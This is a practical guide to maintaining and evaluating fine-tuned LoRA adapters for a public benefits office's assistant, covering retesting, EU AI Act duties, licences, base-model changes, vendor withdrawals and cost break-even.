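In this invented example, the second version answers 87% of claim questions correctly and carries out 10 of 800 harmful requests. Its rate of carrying out harmful requests is now 0.25 percentage points above the base model's, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.3, so the version passes this test. The office wrote new conversations and harmful requests for this round because staff had used the earlier failures to improve the training data. The second version also gives an emergency contact whenever a claimant mentions suicide and meets the other limits, so the office approves it for claimants.

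### What to rerun after a change

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Adapter, including a new seed or checkpoint | All of them |
| Router | Routing accuracy, then every test on the complete system |
| System prompt | All of them, because a harmless instruction can bring back suppressed behaviour |
| Base model | All of them, for every adapter, after any retraining |
| Judge or its instructions | None, but rescore the saved answers of all four systems |

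A new router doesn't change any adapter's weights, so the office can keep its earlier test results for each individual adapter, as long as only one is active at a time. For a small correction to the system prompt, the office might first run 100 prompts that have caused trouble before. This can quickly reveal an obvious fault, but passing this check isn't enough for approval.

### Who answers for the result

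One named person at the office should sign the approval, with the results, the limits and any exceptions attached. That person needs the authority to refuse, which the adapter's developer may not have in practice when there is a deadline to meet.

Legal responsibility depends on the country. The European Union's AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after somebody fine-tunes such a model.

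Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

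Training a typical adapter uses far less compute than this threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and the parameters are the same before and after, so we can compare tokens alone. Suppose the office's base model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, so that the one-third threshold is 5 trillion. The office trains on 3,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each, including the guidance, and makes two passes, for a total of 6 million tokens. That is about 1/830,000 of the threshold. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk says the total must include compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, such as the office's model-written drafts. Even if drafting multiplied the total by ten, it would be about 1/83,000 of the threshold. Thomson Reuters's 200 billion tokens of further pretraining would also fall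 well short on such a model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and that their duties then cover only the modification. It also says the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The compute figure is a poor measure of danger, because an adapter with a few thousand weights can make a model broadly misaligned. Low compute might not exempt a developer who trains a small adapter to strip the refusals from a very capable model from a provider's duties, since the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk.

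The EU's AI Office has begun enforcement since the guidelines came out. It gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the AI Office was preparing further guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, so a team should check for them before a release.

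#### Duties for the whole system

The Act's rules for AI systems cover the complete application, so they still apply to the office when it falls below the compute threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists some uses that give access to essential public services as high-risk, and mentions that AI could unfairly disadvantage people applying for public benefits. An assistant that explains published guidance may not be high-risk, but one that recommends whose claim to accept could well be. The office should get legal advice before moving from explaining guidance to recommending decisions.

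The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Modulos, which sells compliance software, adds that systems already in use by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but that public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

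Under *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, as reproduced by Springlex, someone who puts their own name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, can become its provider. A substantial modification is one that wasn't foreseen or planned in the system's first official assessment. An office that expects to replace its adapter every few months should therefore describe those updates, and the tests for them, in that first assessment.

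#### Licences and hosting terms

The base model's licence or the host's contract adds further conditions. The main differences are:

| | Apache 2.0 licence | Llama 3.1 licence | Hosted fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the adapted weights | The office | The office | Usually the host |
| Limits on use | None beyond the law | Meta's acceptable use policy | The host's usage policy |
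| Sharing the adapted model | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Also display "Built with Llama" and begin the model's name with "Llama" | Usually impossible |
| Who can end access | Nobody, if the office keeps to the terms | Meta, if the office breaks the terms | The host, by retiring the model or the service |

Both licences supply the model without a warranty, so the office can't expect the base model's developer to pay for a wrong answer. A hosting contract may offer more, and the office can negotiate over data protection, security and support. The European Commission says that when a customer fine-tunes a model through a host's interface, control of the weights may help to decide whether the customer or the host counts as the modifier under EU law.

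With a hosted model, the office should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes to the weights or safety filters. Otherwise the host could change the system after approval, and the office's test results would no longer apply to the version claimants are using.

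## Keeping adapters working when the base model changes

A new version of the base model can make an approved adapter useless. Hosts retire old models, phone makers replace theirs in system updates, and the benefits office may itself want a newer base with fewer faults. Although the adapter file stays the same, the office has not tested it with the new base model.

### Why an adapter fits only one set of weights

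LoRA training finds an update that gives good answers when added to one particular matrix. Suppose that matrix is a single weight of 2, the input is 1 and the right output is 3. Training produces an update of +1. The base model's developer then releases a better version with a weight of 2.8. Without an adapter, the new model outputs 2.8, which is off by 0.2. Adding the old adapter raises the output to 3.8 and the error to 0.8.

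A model retrained from scratch causes a deeper problem, because it may store the same information in different places. Suppose the old base records "asks about rent" as the first number in a list x and "in distress" as the second, and the next matrix is W. A new base could hold the two numbers in the opposite order. If P is the matrix that swaps them, the new list is Px and the new matrix is WPᵀ. The two models then give exactly the same result:

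(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx

The old adapter still applies BA, though, so it now outputs BA(Px), which generally differs from BAx. An adapter that had learned to use the four-line format for questions about rent might now use it for people in distress, even though the two base models behave identically without the adapter.

If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the multiplication is impossible and the software reports an error. A new version with the same dimensions is more dangerous, because the old adapter loads normally and its answers may look plausible. The office can prevent this by recording a fingerprint of the base model's weights with each adapter and having the server refuse to load the adapter on a base model that doesn't match. Compressing the base model to fewer bits also changes its weights, so the compressed model needs its own fingerprint and tests.

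### What the office has to repeat

The first job after an update is to find out whether the adapter is still necessary. Staff run the new base with good instructions on the 400 claim questions, and if it does well enough, they retire the adapter. Otherwise the work is:

1. Refresh the training data. Of the office's 3,000 examples, 600 teach the adapter to respond as the old base did to unrelated requests, harmful requests and people in distress. The office should collect new responses from the new base and have staff approve them. If it reuses the old ones, training will pull the new model back towards its predecessor's refusals.
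2. Train again, with a fresh search for the learning rate and at least three seeds.
3. Repeat the whole test plan, comparing the adapted model with the new base. If the new base is safer than the old one, a comparison with the old base could hide the loss of that improvement.
4. Reset whatever depends on the model's activations or weights, such as a detector's threshold or a correction like SaLoRA's.

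The office should keep the old base model and adapter in service until the new pair passes its tests. It can do this only if it controls the old base model or the model's host still offers it.

Computing is probably a small part of the cost. *Training Custom Adapters* reports training an Apple adapter on a MacBook Air in about 69 minutes, using a small sample dataset. Most of the cost is the time of the people who check examples and read test answers, and they must repeat much of that work for every version.

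### Apple's adapter toolkit

In 2025, Apple gave app developers access to the language model that runs on its devices and a toolkit for training their own LoRA adapters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommended trying instructions and tools first. An adapter was worth considering if these weren't accurate or consistent enough, or if the model had to become an expert in a subject or follow a particular style, format or policy. An adapter could also shorten a prompt full of examples, or replace a customised model that the developer was paying to run on a server.

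Apple estimated that a basic task would take 100 to 1,000 examples and a complex one more than 5,000. Training required a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with suitable graphics cards. Each adapter took up about 160 megabytes, so Apple told developers to keep adapters on a server and have each device download only the one that matched its system. Developers had to ask Apple for permission before releasing an app with an adapter.

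Apple's system normally speeds up generation by using a small draft model to predict the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in one pass. An adapter changes the main model's output, so the developer also had to train a matching draft model or go without the speed-up. Developers who kept it had to retrain both the adapter and the draft model for each version of the base model.

Each toolkit contained the weights of one version of the system model, and a developer whose users had different versions needed an adapter for each. Apple advised running the same standard evaluation on every adapter and model version, and testing for safety as well. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions so far: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. In Apple's *Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a question-and-answer session, an engineer said the on-device model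 typically gets a big update about twice a year.

The last toolkit, 26.0.0, covers all of system 26, and Apple lists no separate release for the new model in 26.4. A cautious developer would therefore have tested an existing adapter on 26.4 before relying on it.

#### The end of support

In June 2026, a developer with custom adapters in several apps asked in the Apple forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* when the toolkit for system 27 would appear. The reply was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." Apple gave no reason. According to its download page, toolkit 26.0.0 is the last release and doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's systems. An app that relied on an adapter therefore needs a different solution on new systems and has to keep the adapter for people who haven't upgraded.

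Apple expanded its general models at the same time. According to Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026), it rebuilt the on-device model from the ground up, improved its logic and tool use, and added image input. Developers can also use a much larger model on Apple's servers, which reasons before it answers and has a 32,000-token context. It is free for developers whose apps have had fewer than 2 million first-time downloads. A new search tool retrieves documents on the device. These additions cover several of the reasons Apple had given for training an adapter, particularly accuracy and specialist knowledge. They may be why Apple dropped adapters, but that is a guess.

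Developers who still want custom weights can supply a whole model. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* describes a common interface for language models, with packages for running a developer's own model on the device. The developer can train an adapter for an open-weight model, merge it into the model's weights and ship the result, which system updates will not change.

Giving each app its own model takes far more storage than using adapters. An Apple engineer suggested a rule of thumb of keeping such models below about 2 gigabytes on an iPhone. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), another engineer explained that apps from different developers can't share a model. Ten apps with their own 2-gigabyte models would take up 20 gigabytes, while ten adapters for Apple's shared model took up 1.6 gigabytes.

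Developers who rely on prompts also have to maintain them. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* advises testing an app's prompts on both the old and new models for unexpected differences. But a developer can rewrite a broken prompt in an afternoon, and can often use the same prompt on both versions.

### OpenAI's end to self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI ran its fine-tuning service on its own computers and kept the weights. It didn't generally tell customers whether a customised model was an adapter or a full copy, so what happened next is evidence about customised weights in general.

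On 7 May 2026, OpenAI notified customers that it would close the service in stages. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access that day. From 2 July, any organisation that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost access. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers can't start new training jobs.

A fine-tuned model keeps running only as long as its base model does. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A version of GPT-4.1 trained in the first days of January will be usable for less than two weeks. OpenAI announced this on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Customers should therefore have a tested replacement ready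 before any notice arrives.

The recommended replacements are general models, and they don't last long either. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in April that it would remove fine-tuned versions of several older models on 23 October. It suggested replacing fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano, but has since announced that GPT-5.4 nano will shut down on 1 April 2027. A customer who switched in October would have to move again within six months.

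OpenAI also planned to close its hosted evaluation platform on 30 November. A team should keep its own copies of its test questions, scoring instructions and training examples. If they are stored only on a provider's platform, the team can lose the means of checking a replacement just when it needs one.

#### OpenAI's reason

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email explaining the decision to developers. OpenAI said it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

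This is plausible for formats and simple instructions, since several of the large gains in *Adaptive Minds* came from learning a format. But OpenAI published no figures with the email, and a company also saves money by running fewer customised models. Its account therefore doesn't establish that customers no longer benefit.

In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user of fine-tuned GPT-4.1 disagrees, saying that prompts and retrieval aren't enough to give a character a consistent personality. Maiya and colleagues likewise found that trained personas persisted more reliably than instructed ones, though their models were much smaller. OpenAI has stopped letting ordinary customers train specialised variants, but it still trains its own, such as GPT-6 Cyber, so the change doesn't mean it has concluded that specialised training has no value.

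### Where customisation continues

Other companies have continued to offer customisation or invested more in it. IBM released Granite Switch, with twelve built-in adapters, in the same month OpenAI announced its withdrawal. Because IBM ships the adapters and the base model together, its customers don't have to match versions themselves. But an office that adds its own adapter still has to retrain that adapter for each new Granite model it adopts.

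In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that trains LoRA adapters for open-weight models. Customers write the training procedure and supply the data, and Tinker runs the training on its own machines. Customers can download the adapters, so if Tinker closed, they could still run them on another copy of the same base model.

Sawers reported in May that Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini and that Amazon's Bedrock service offered it for Claude. A customised version of a closed model carries the same risk as one at OpenAI, because the host decides when to withdraw the base model.

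Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss says a few companies with dedicated teams, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Thomson Reuters, which does a lot of training in-house, belongs in the first group. An office with one adapter and no machine-learning staff looks much more like the second, so it should have a particularly good reason to train.

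#### Keeping an open-weight base

With an open-weight model, the owner decides when to change the base. If the office keeps a copy of the weights under a suitable licence, its adapter will work with that copy for years. The office can skip several releases, then spend a month comparing a new base with the old one, which claimants continue to use in the meantime.

Keeping the old base model also has drawbacks. A frozen model gets no safety improvements, while people keep finding new ways around its refusals. General models keep improving, so an adapter that was clearly worthwhile in its first year may do worse in its second than a newer general model with a plain prompt. The office should compare the two at least once a year, even if nothing has forced it to change.

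### Moving an adapter or generating a new one

In 2024, Runqian Wang, Soumya Ghosh and colleagues described Trans-LoRA, a method that moves an adapter's behaviour to a new base model without the original training data. This helps a host that served a customer's adapter but never had permission to keep the customer's documents.

The method trains a new adapter for the new base model instead of converting the old adapter's weights. A language model is given a few real examples and writes many similar requests. A second trained model keeps the requests that look most like the original data. The old base model and adapter answer these, and the new adapter is trained on the answers. In tests with Llama and Gemma models, the new adapters did at least as well as the old ones and usually better, even when the two base models came from different families.

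The benefits office still has its own examples, so it would gain less from this. The new adapter would also be trained on the old one's mistakes. If the old adapter answered some harmful requests or cited the wrong paragraph in certain cases, the new one would learn to do the same. Good task accuracy on the new base doesn't rule this out, so the office would still have to repeat every safety test.

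Text-to-LoRA, which Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI published in 2025, generates an adapter from a written description of a task, using one pass through a hypernetwork instead of a training run. A hypernetwork is a network whose output is another network's weights. For each matrix in the base model, this one takes the description and the matrix's position and returns the factors A and B.

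After learning from nine existing adapters, the hypernetwork produced adapters that performed as well as the originals on the same tasks. A version of the hypernetwork trained on hundreds of tasks also produced useful adapters for tasks it hadn't seen, though these performed worse than adapters trained specifically for those tasks. A short description can't contain everything a model would learn from 3,000 examples, such as which exceptions matter in paragraph 4.2.

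Generated adapters still depend on a particular base model, because the hypernetwork was trained to generate weights for that model. When the model changes, someone has to train the hypernetwork again. Retraining it could still save work for a provider with hundreds of adapters, but it saves little for an office with three. Generating adapters quickly would also make testing the slowest step, and people might be tempted to skip it.

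### When an adapter pays for itself

Suppose training and testing an adapter cost $20,000 for each base version, and the adapter saves $0.004 on every call. The saving could come from leaving out 4,000 tokens of rules and examples, at a price of $1 per million tokens. The number of calls needed to recover the cost is

N = F / s

where F is the fixed cost and s is the saving per call. Here N is 20,000 / 0.004, or 5 million calls.

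The saving may shrink. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the saving fell by the same factor, it would be about $0.0003 a call, and the adapter would need 65 million calls. The number of calls per day depends on how long the base version lasts:

| Life of the base version | Calls a day at the original saving | Calls a day at a thirteenth of it |
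|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27,000 | 356,000 |
| 1 year | 14,000 | 178,000 |
| 2 years | 7,000 | 89,000 |

In practice the saving would decline gradually. If it shrank steadily by a factor of 13 each year, the total saving over all future years would be a year's saving at the original rate divided by the natural logarithm of 13, which is about 2.56. An office with 10,000 calls a day would save $14,600 a year at the original rate, so its total saving would never exceed about $5,700. It would not recover the $20,000, even if the base model never changed.

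Savings needn't fall that fast. Epoch's figure tracks the cost of a fixed level of performance, which includes the benefit of switching to newer, cheaper models, so the price of any one model need not fall 13-fold. If the office stays on the same base model and the price stays at $1 per million tokens, leaving out 4,000 tokens still saves $0.004, although a cheaper alternative may have appeared. The cost of answering benchmark questions may also fall faster than the cost of the office's own work.

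Part of the saving may come from staff time rather than computing. Suppose the adapter prevents one $3 correction in every thousand calls, so that $0.003 of the $0.004 saved per call is staff time and $0.001 is computing. A 13-fold fall in computing costs would then reduce the total saving only to about $0.0031 per call, and the adapter would pay for itself after 6.5 million calls. The fixed cost could also fall if models take over more of the drafting and checking.

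Other changes can reduce the saving even when prices stay the same. Many hosts charge less for a prompt they have already cached. If the office paid a tenth of the normal price for the repeated 4,000 tokens, leaving them out would save $0.0004 per call, and the adapter would need 50 million calls to break even. If a new general model followed a short instruction equally well, the adapter would save nothing.

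An adapter can recover its cost much sooner by giving better answers than by giving cheaper ones. In the invented test results, the approved adapter answered 87% of claim questions correctly, and the base model with instructions answered 74%. If each wrong answer costs $1 of a caseworker's time to correct, the adapter saves $0.13 per question and recovers its $20,000 after about 154,000 questions. This calculation applies only while the office can't use the general model, which scored 91%. If the rules on claimants' data change, or a local model of that quality becomes available, the office should redo the calculation before it pays to retrain the adapter.
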